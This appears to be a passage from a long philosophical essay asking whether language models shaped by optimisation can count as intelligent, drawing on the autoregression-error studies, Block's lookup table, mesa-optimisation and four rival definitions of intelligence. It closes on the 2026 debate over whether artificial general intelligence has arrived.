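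How far optimisation should lower the initial odds that a system is intelligent depends on what the system was optimised to do. A leaf insect only has to look like a leaf to a bird, but a language model has to continue text of nearly every kind. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that predicting what follows "In summary" gives a model practice at summarising, and predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" gives it practice at arithmetic. A trick is nearly always the simplest way to meet one narrow demand. But a language model has to meet millions of different demands with a limited number of weights. A separate trick for each would take up many weights, and a method that serves many demands may need fewer. The same reasoning that lowers the odds for the leaf insect could therefore raise them for a language model, and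 we need evidence about particular systems to tell which effect is larger.

### The wasp, the stored answers and the chess engine

Philosophers have long used the digger wasp *Sphex* to warn against reading intelligence into clever behaviour. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The inspection looks prudent, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket forty times, with the same result each time.

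The story of the wasp that rechecks its burrow every time its cricket is moved is less reliable than it sounds. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story's history and pointed out that Fabre had also described wasps from another colony that took the cricket straight into the burrow after two or three interruptions. Most retellings had left those wasps out.

Even in its simple form, the wasp story does not support the claim that a thing's origin rules out intelligence. The evidence against the wasp's intelligence is her behaviour when someone changes the situation, and that evidence would be just as strong if she had been built in a workshop. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish two sceptical strategies. The "robustness strategy" looks for failures on slightly altered tasks, and the "etiological strategy" appeals to a model's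 causal history. They conclude that neither gives a knock-down argument against attributing mental states to models.

They think robustness tests can be informative but warn that a single failure seldom shows that an ability is missing. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although in the Bible the Ark was Noah's. We do not conclude from this mistake that these people can't understand questions.

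In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a harder case, a computer that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever you type, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test that fits within the limit, but Block argued that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the people who filled its memory did all the thinking. If he is right, behaviour alone can never prove intelligence, which supports the mechanism version.

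Block's complaint, however, is about how the machine works. If the same table of answers had come about by accident, looking up answers in it would be no more intelligent. And a language model can't be such a table. If only ten sensible words could follow at each point, there would be 10^80 possible conversations of 80 words, while GPT-3 has fewer than 10^12 weights. A model that answers sensibly across so many conversations has to compute most of its answers. Even *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), which denies that language models have beliefs or communicative intentions, contrasts their use of language with a search through stored text.

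Chess engines show that computing an answer is not enough for general intelligence either. They play far better than any human, even in positions nobody has seen before, but they can do nothing else. Engineers and chess experts wrote much of IBM's Deep Blue by hand, while DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Yet nobody thinks Deep Blue was the more intelligent of the two because it relied less on optimisation. If we hesitate to call either intelligent, it is because they are so narrow.

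### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called what the wasp and the chess engine have in common "competence without comprehension". He credited the idea to Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection produces excellent wings without understanding flight, and a computer does sums without knowing what a number is.

Dennett applied the phrase "competence without comprehension" to human brains too, so it doesn't settle the case against language models, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. No neuron understands anything. In his view, comprehension comes in degrees and results when enough competences work together in the right way. Someone who accepts this can't dismiss a model as merely competent, and has to say which competences it lacks. Others reject Dennett's account altogether. John Searle, for instance, held that no amount of symbol manipulation adds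 up to understanding. But his argument would apply equally to a program written by hand, so it too gives optimisation no special role.

"Optimisation" is ambiguous in this debate. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. A *selection* process, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, produces many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, gets a single attempt and has to steer as it goes.

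One kind of optimisation can be nested inside another. A chess program has to steer through a real game, where every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. An optimiser, such as a training procedure, can also produce a model that does its own searching and is therefore an optimiser too. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this *mesa-optimisation* in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They contrast such a model with a bottle cap, which keeps water in very well but does no searching, because its designers did all the optimising.

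"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. Demski thinks this is too narrow because it excludes plants and probably most guided missiles, which pursue targets without searching. He also admits that his own distinction is not sharp.

"It is only optimisation" could therefore mean that a language model is merely a product of optimisation, like the bottle cap, or that it also optimises, like the chess program. Every trained model is a product of optimisation, but it may also search and plan, as people do even though they are products of natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so neither a model's success at tasks nor a description of its training can establish that it is one. Being an optimiser would not be enough for general intelligence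 either, since a car's route planner also searches.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

If a model's origin is evidence about how it works, we should be able to use the origin to predict its behaviour. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression*, adapting a method from biology. Biologists can infer something about a species' abilities from what it had to do to survive. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. "Autoregression" is a technical name for next-word prediction, and McCoy and colleagues asked what errors we should expect from a system trained to do it.

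Their main example is rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, and how plausible the hidden sentence is should make no difference. But a language model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a proposed decoding fits the coded text. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, this factor would be zero for every wrong answer and would determine the answer by itself. With imperfect learning, it is slightly above zero for some wrong answers, so the second factor, how likely the sentence is in general, also affects the answer.

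Suppose a model must decode the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Judging by the letters alone, "owl" is 9 times as likely as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end such a sentence. The combined odds are then about 110 to 1 in favour of "own", the wrong word. These figures are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own". It also changed "otters" to "others" and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility". When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each sentence with a less likely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likelier, wrong word more often than the right one.

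The effect appeared in many tasks. For GPT-4, accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Likelier or commoner version | Accuracy | Less likely or rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Improbable word sequence | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Improbable word sequence | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Random word sequence | 2% |
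| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

By the paper's estimate, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in internet text as reverse alphabetical order, whereas ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common. Sorting numbers therefore served as a check, and GPT-4 did almost equally well in both orders, scoring 82% and 80%. The version published in 2024 adds Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and reports the same kinds of effect.

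These results are strong support for the artefact view, stronger than anything in Vannacci's letter, because McCoy and colleagues predicted the errors from the training objective before finding them. Someone who understands rot-13 can decode an odd sentence about as well as an ordinary one. GPT-4 evidently wasn't applying a general procedure, or at least not reliably.

It still decoded 13% of the improbable sentences. These were shuffled nonsense and are very unlikely to have been in the training data, so stored sentences cannot explain that success. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and say they have not shown that models can't do the harder ones. They also compare these difficulties to the aches of the human back, which arise partly because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs. Humans still walk upright despite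 this trace of their origin.

They did not test people on the same sentences. They expect that people would show similar but weaker effects, and there is some reason to think so, because readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle.

### Whether the traces fade

The models in those experiments mostly answered immediately, and their main training was next-word prediction. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was also trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1 on some of the same tasks. This version did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

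With o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. Earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters, but o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. This was partly a ceiling effect, since the gap returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i". On some tasks, o1 also used far more reasoning tokens for the rare version, even when its accuracy was the same.

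McCoy and colleagues see this as support for their method, since a model optimised for two things should show traces of both. It is also what we would expect if a general procedure was gradually replacing guesses based on familiarity. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) examined step-by-step cipher decoding and found several processes at work together, including both reasoning and memorisation. Accuracy generally fell as the number of letter-shifting steps rose, as it would if the model were carrying out the steps and sometimes making mistakes. Accuracy was also higher for likely answers, and it jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps but is by far the most familiar, a sign of memorisation.

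Model size also affects how common a task must be in the training data before a model learns it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted two artificial tasks into training data at controlled frequencies, and trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. The larger models learned tasks that were too rare for the smaller ones to learn.

Newer models still show traces of their training, though. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which letter shift had produced them. No answer was correct, but the models chose some shifts more often than others. These shifts differed from model to model, and the models' shared training objective cannot explain that difference.

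The size of a trace left by optimisation can also depend on the test. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measured whether six models could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences as the words became rarer. On one type of sentence, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6% when the models answered yes or no, but only from 66.6% to 65.0% when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For some other types, the pattern was reversed.

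Counting letters shows how hard it can be to say where an error comes from. Models were notorious for miscounting the "r"s in "strawberry", and *Deflating Deflationism* compares this to a problem of perception, because a model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words correctly when McCoy and colleagues asked them to. Familiarity also affected the count, since the models were better at counting to 100 than to many smaller but rarer numbers, such as 59.

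By 2026, models had become much better at counting letters. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, which got 80.3% of answers right without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. This may reflect a general improvement, but the failure to count the r's in "strawberry" was famous by then, and developers may have trained their models specifically to count letters.

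## Four definitions of intelligence and what each says about growth

Suppose developers did train their models specifically to count letters, and the models now count them perfectly. Whether the models are any more intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" means, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. Four definitions are especially relevant here because the same rise in scores can count as a gain in intelligence under one but not under another.

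### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a sentence that tries to capture what most expert definitions share: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts. An environment is anything that responds to the agent with observations and with rewards, which are numbers that show how well the agent is doing. A chess game can be an environment, and so can a maze. The agent's intelligence is then

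Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

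This weighting favours agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter think that preferring 10 is part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees that intelligence has to do with good decisions in many environments, but rejects this view.

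Under this definition, any broad gain counts as growth in intelligence, whatever produced it. Legg and Hutter say that an agent's internal workings do not matter, and they would accept even an enormous table of stored answers, like Block's machine, if it performed well enough. A narrow gain, however, adds almost nothing. They give Deep Blue a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Learning to count letters would hardly change a model's score either.

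Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes a workable substitute. Legg and Hutter also give what seems a fair answer to this objection when they point out that the standard mathematical definition of a random sequence has the same problem, and statisticians still test for randomness.

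The dependence on a programming language is more serious. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, or "reference machine", in which it is written. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter hoped that the choice between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an unlucky choice can overturn the ranking. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original machine, can score as close as you like to the minimum on another. Any behaviour that a computer can carry out can score as close as you like to the maximum on a machine chosen to suit it. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that gives no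 further reward to an agent once it departs from the chosen behaviour.

Such machines are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them, and Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". The weights are odd even on an ordinary machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with descriptions of up to 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. Most of what people want from an AI system, such as competent legal work, would take a far longer description and so would barely affect the score.

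### Efficient optimisation in many domains

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post, he explains how one could measure the optimisation part:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved).

Say there are eight routes to work and you want the shortest. If you find the second shortest, two of the eight routes are at least as good as yours, so you have achieved log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimisation. Finding the shortest would have achieved 3 bits, and finding the best of 1,024 routes would achieve 10. You have to know what the agent prefers, because a long route is a success for someone who wants exercise. When there are infinitely many outcomes, you also need a way to weight them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later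 post, suggests weighting each one by how likely it would be if the agent took no action.

"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do what the other does, whereas people can learn to do both by watching. "Efficient" means that an optimiser is less intelligent if it needs more resources to get the same result. Natural selection works in many domains, since it produced bees, beavers and people, but it needs so many trials that Yudkowsky considers it very stupid by human standards.

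If intelligence is a kind of optimisation, showing that a model optimises doesn't show that it lacks intelligence, just as showing that something is an animal doesn't show that it isn't a dog. The model may well lack intelligence, but a sceptic who accepts Yudkowsky's definition has to show that it is narrow or wasteful.

This definition counts the optimising that a model does itself, not the optimising its developers do to train it. More optimisation during training therefore makes a model more intelligent in this sense only if the model then hits smaller targets, works in more domains or uses fewer resources.

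The weak point of the definition is how to count resources. Optimisation power alone can't be enough because, as a reader commented under the post, wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing it by the resources used, but the economist Robin Hanson replied that simple division makes little sense. A small calculation supports Hanson. A program that guesses at random needs about 1,000 guesses to hit a one-in-1,000 target, which is worth 10 bits, and about a million guesses to hit a one-in-a-million target, which is worth 20. It scores 0.01 bits per guess on the first target and 0.00002 on the second, so the same program would be rated 500 times less intelligent on the harder target. A fair comparison has to hold either the target or the resources fixed.

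### Learning a lot from a little

When a person plays chess well, we can safely conclude that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and a person needs a general ability to learn in order to get good at it. We can't conclude the same about a chess program, because its makers may have supplied the skill directly. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks. Chollet says that developers can give a system as much skill as they like if they can use unlimited data or built-in knowledge.

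He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains per unit of prior knowledge and experience. In his formula, the intelligence of a system is the average, over all tasks T in some chosen range, of

ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E), summed over every course of training C that gets the system to skill level θ.

The threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, ω is the value we place on solving it, and Pr(C) is the probability of that course of training. The other three quantities refer to the shortest program that solves the task.

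- P, the priors, is the share of that program that the system contains before training.
- E, the experience, is the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, divided by the length of the program. If a slow learner has to see the same thing a hundred times, it counts each time. If a quick learner has already understood it, the repeats cost nothing.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that is still missing if you have the initial system and the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

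The simplest rule that fits the training examples can fail on new ones. Suppose a learner has to work out which points on a line are labelled "true", and sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but −0.1 turns out to be true as well. A task with surprises of this kind has a high generalisation difficulty, whereas a task that only repeats the training examples has a difficulty of zero and earns no credit.

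Suppose two systems both reach 90% on the same task, one after ten examples and the other after a million. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 of those bits, so P = 0.2. Let ω be 1 and GD be 0.5, and assume each example contains an average of 80 bits of relevant information that the system has not yet absorbed.

| | Ten examples | A million examples |
|---|---|---|
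| Skill (θ) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 10 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.8 | 1,000,000 × 80 / 1,000 = 80,000 |
| Priors plus experience | 1.0 | 80,000.2 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.45 | 0.0000056 |

The figures are invented, but they show that two systems with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in intelligence. By this definition, one is 80,000 times as intelligent as the other. In practice the gap would probably be even wider, because a system given a million examples has less to work out, which lowers the generalisation difficulty.

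On this definition, a higher score counts as growth only if the system needed less to achieve it. This is the most useful of the four definitions for someone who suspects that the gains came from more data. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) defends the same idea, partly because it removes the advantage of large corporations, which can afford the most data. Chollet suggests that developers could build an intelligent system by optimising for an approximation of his formula, so he does not support the claim that optimisation excludes intelligence.

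However, it is often unclear what counts as experience. A language model may pick up a new task from ten examples in its prompt. It looks like the quick learner in the table if its earlier training counts as part of the starting system, but it may look much more like the slow one if that training counts as experience, depending on how much of the training text was relevant. The choice can make a very large difference because priors can never exceed 1 in the formula, while experience has no upper limit.

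Chollet treats a neural network together with its training procedure as the intelligent system, and the trained network as only its product. On that view, the training text would count as experience. For people, he counts what evolution built in as priors and what they learn from birth onward as experience. One could reply that training does for a model what both evolution and schooling do for a person, with no obvious line between the two. Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar priors, and no language model has priors much like a baby's.

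Others object to treating learning as essential to intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) imagines a language model with fixed weights that always answers correctly in some domain, and still calls it intelligent in that domain. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position. It doubts that intelligence *is* efficient learning but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. This disagreement would not trouble Chollet much, since he says other definitions may be valid and he wants his to be useful for research.

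### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues also care about economy, but chiefly economy of ideas. They see intelligence as the use of compact internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems, quickly and with little energy. People often extend such concepts to new cases by analogy. An example is the inverse-square law,

strength at distance r = constant × source / r².

Gravity, electrical attraction and sound all fall to a quarter of their strength when the distance from the source doubles. The source is a mass for gravity and a charge for electrical attraction, and for sound it can be the power of a loudspeaker. Someone who understands the law for gravity can apply it to sound by changing the term for the source.

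A calculator has nothing like this. Engineers put in each of its many excellent methods for arithmetic, and it can't detect that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues write that a gifted mathematician, who often does sums rather badly, is "not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". They attribute the mathematician's intelligence to explaining more and more with a modest set of basic ideas, which they call doing "more with less", as opposed to adding a new method for each new problem, which is doing "more with more".

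So a model that gains ten abilities becomes more intelligent if it gains them by extending one idea it already had, but only more capable if it gains them from ten separate new routines. Test scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Another sign of compact understanding is how little explanation a learner needs. Krakauer and colleagues describe research in which monkeys and people learned which symbols went together in two different contexts. Both could learn the hidden contexts by trial and error, and then showed the same kind of activity pattern in the hippocampus, a brain region. But people could also acquire that pattern within minutes from a spoken instruction. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a language model. Models do follow new instructions without retraining, but it is still unclear whether an instruction reorganises anything inside them.

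The definition has no formula and no unit for counting concepts, so it is hard to say how much "less" a system is using. A more basic objection is that economy may be a human constraint rather than part of intelligence. People have to be economical because they have small memories and short lives. Legg and Hutter say that limits on computing resources are either superfluous in a definition of intelligence or wrong. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. And if engineers discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that its feats were intelligent just because it had resources to spare. Krakauer and colleagues partly concede this when they call compact solutions the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species".

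The objection is strong against counting energy, but much weaker against counting concepts. A compact rule is useful even to a machine with unlimited power, because it covers cases nobody has met yet. Unlike a list of past measurements, the inverse-square law gives an answer for a distance no one has measured. Krakauer and colleagues would have a stronger definition if they dropped the energy requirement and kept the one about concepts.

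### A calculator, a chess engine, a child and a frontier model

The definitions agree on simple machines and differ most on the systems in dispute. Nobody has computed how any of the definitions applies to these cases, so the table shows only what each one seems to imply.

| | Success in all environments | Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Skill-acquisition efficiency | More with less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
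| Calculator | Very low | Very low: one narrow domain | None: it learns nothing | None: separate built-in methods |
| Chess engine | Very low, despite superhuman chess | Powerful, but in one domain | None in play; a little in training, if it taught itself | Little: its ideas stay in chess |
| Child | Unclear | High: many domains, few resources | High: learns new tasks from few examples | High: reuses ideas and learns from being told |
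| Frontier model | Probably high, and rising with every broad gain | High for breadth; efficiency depends on whether training costs count | Depends on what counts as experience | Undecided without evidence from inside |

The strangest entry is the child's under Legg and Hutter's definition. They say they don't know how well even an adult would do, because the human brain specialises in the kind of information that human senses provide, which is nothing like most computable environments. They suggest that some machine-learning programs might not be far behind. Chollet sees this as a reason to reject a universal scale, and argues that a measure of general intelligence has to be about tasks that matter to people. A definition has a problem if it can't clearly rank a child above a simple learning program, but one built around human tasks and priors could miss a very different kind of intelligence.

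Chollet's definition gives different results for a chess engine and for the procedure that trains one. A finished engine that no longer learns has no intelligence under this definition, however well it plays. The procedure that trained AlphaZero counts as somewhat intelligent because it turned practice games into skill, but it needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

A frontier model counts as intelligent under any definition that requires only breadth. Under the other definitions, the result depends partly on whether we count the resources used to train it. If we ignore training, the model uses very few resources to answer a hard question. If we include training, we should presumably spread those resources over all the questions the model will ever answer. The model would then count as more intelligent if more people used it, which would be odd.

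### When the two views disagree only about the word

Some of the disagreement between the artefact and competence views comes from these differences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current systems have artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on performance, but not under one based on skill acquisition. Aguilera Briones describes three influential attempts to define the term as "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one quantity. More evidence about capability therefore can't settle every dispute.

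A company could build huge training sets for 500 kinds of office work, and its next model might then do all 500 well. Someone who follows Legg and Hutter would say that the model has become more intelligent, at least a little, because it succeeds in more environments. Someone who follows Chollet would say that the skills came from the training data and don't show greater intelligence. The two may agree about every fact, including how the company trained the model and what it can do, and disagree only about whether to call the result intelligence.

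The measurement version of the artefact view does not depend on which definition is used, because a score that rises because answers leaked is not a sign of growing intelligence under any of the four. The targeting version rarely depends on the definition either, since all four give some weight to breadth. The choice of definition matters to it only when developers target nearly everything, as in the office example.

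With the mechanism version, much more of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter treat what happens inside a system as irrelevant, while Krakauer and colleagues treat it as decisive. So people who argue over whether good performance is enough for intelligence may be using different definitions. Once they agree on one, a factual question may remain, such as whether a model reuses a few compact concepts or keeps thousands of separate routines.

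None of the four definitions makes a system unintelligent just because optimisation produced it. Krakauer and colleagues come closest, but even they accept that systems that learn can form compact concepts.

The definitions also overlap more than the office example suggests. Legg and Hutter don't count the computation an agent uses, but an agent that learns quickly still collects more reward on their measure because it wastes less time on bad actions. A model that could learn unfamiliar kinds of tasks in many fields, quickly and with little computation, from a handful of examples, would do well under their definition, Yudkowsky's and Chollet's. Krakauer and colleagues would still want to examine how the model works internally, though learning that fast would be hard to explain if the model had to build a separate routine for every task.

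## When lasting gains are evidence of general competence

The competence view relies on the fact that we judge other people by what they do. Its main recent defence is a February 2026 *Nature* article by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, to which Vannacci replied in a letter.

### The argument from behaviour

The argument of Chen and colleagues has roughly four premises.

1. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities are broad and deep enough, with ordinary people as the standard of "enough".
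2. We infer general intelligence in people from their behaviour, and we should judge machines in the same way.
3. Evidence accumulates through harder and harder levels, and leading models have passed all but the hardest, revolutionary discovery.
4. Rival explanations of the models' performance predicted failures that did not happen.

Therefore general intelligence is the best explanation of the performance.

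Breadth here means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in each. Neither has a sharp threshold. Perfection isn't required, because no person knows everything or can solve every problem.

For the first level of evidence, basic literacy and adequate conversation, Johnson mentions a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. This suggests that the model is very good at seeming human, which may not be the same as thinking well. The second level, which includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, is better evidence because seeming human doesn't make a proof correct.

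The rivals in premise 4 are the lookup table, which stores its answers in advance, and the "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them. A stochastic parrot should fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models keep solving such problems, and that sceptics then predict failure on something harder. They argue that a hypothesis revised in this way after every success has become a dogma. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of the same "neverending shell game", in which people insist that nobody ever doubted AI's latest feat and promise to reconsider after the next one.

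The charge is fair against anyone whose only prediction is that AI will fail at whatever it has not done yet. But sceptics sometimes change their claims because they have learned something. A sceptic may replace "models repeat stored text" with "models do well where a computer can check the answers", and the new claim can be tested. McCoy and colleagues made a testable sceptical prediction when they forecast that models would make errors on improbable sentences.

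Defenders of the competence view can also adjust it to avoid counterexamples. If they can call every missing ability inessential, no failure will count against their view. Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Critics object that language models have no body, set no goals of their own and learn slowly. Chen and colleagues answer that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, that the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked, and that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one. Each answer has some force. But Daniel Story, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, finds it puzzling that they define general intelligence by what humans can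 do and then call a demand for human motor abilities anthropocentric.

In the same comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection to Premise 2. He argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the evidence, including how the behaviour came about. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent a long time making things that only look like fruit.

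Maudlin is right that we should be more careful with a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike text. But that is a reason for better tests, just as people surrounded by imitation fruit could still check a piece by cutting it open. Maudlin also says that no output could ever convince him by itself, since a big enough lookup table, like Block's, could produce the same output. He considers the table's impossible size irrelevant. It is irrelevant to what intelligence *means*, but it matters when we are looking for the best explanation of what an actual model does.

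### Like behaviour from unlike processes

The psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Nature* with the letter *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, objects mainly that very different processes can produce similar behaviour and that benchmarks reveal little about how a system copes with novelty.

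Quattrociocchi and colleagues illustrate the objection about processes with a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained context. The example is a good one because the pigeons can't have memorised the new pictures, so they must have learned something about what people look like. Although that success is strong evidence against memorisation, it is weak evidence of broad ability, since nobody would expect the same birds to pick out the photographs in which people are quarrelling.

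Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They cite a study of medical models that stayed accurate when the researchers withheld key inputs but became unstable when they made minor changes to the questions. A model that answers correctly without the information it needs must be getting the answer from somewhere else.

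They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of artificial general intelligence, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the stricter standard. That definition only partly supports their case. It requires success in a huge range of environments, far wider than any benchmark covers, but sets no conditions on what happens inside the system. Anyone who adopts it can object that the behavioural evidence is too narrow, but not that it is only behavioural.

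Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) take the complaint about processes further in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a model's output may be indistinguishable from a human judgement even though the mechanism behind it is not a form of judgement. They call the resulting condition "epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation of the evidence.

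### How people and models judged news sites

The main evidence for this comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. Six language models classified 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The researchers compared these classifications with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites by fixed standards. The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about a third of these as unreliable.

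Some models did almost as well when they saw only the site's address. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. Loru and colleagues infer that the models may rely more on associations from training than on the page's content. That seems plausible, although a well-read person could also rate a famous newspaper without opening it.

They then gave the same procedure to 50 people untrained in fact-checking and to a group of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups assessed, the agents flagged every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, the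 agents favoured openness about site ownership, which people rarely chose, while people cared more about professional writing and manipulative language.

The agents and the people seem to have judged by different standards. This hardly seems to count against the agents, since checking who is behind a site is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. The evidence is also entirely behavioural, consisting of verdicts, chosen criteria and the keywords that models gave as reasons. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether a system has the processes that general intelligence needs. But if differences in behaviour can show that two processes differ, detailed similarity across many cases should be at least some evidence that they are alike.

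In their reply, they also attribute more to the study than it contains. They say people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement when the evidence was mixed, while models stayed confident. In the published experiment, people rated each criterion from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to "Is this website reliable?" The experiment did not measure confidence or include an option to withhold a verdict.

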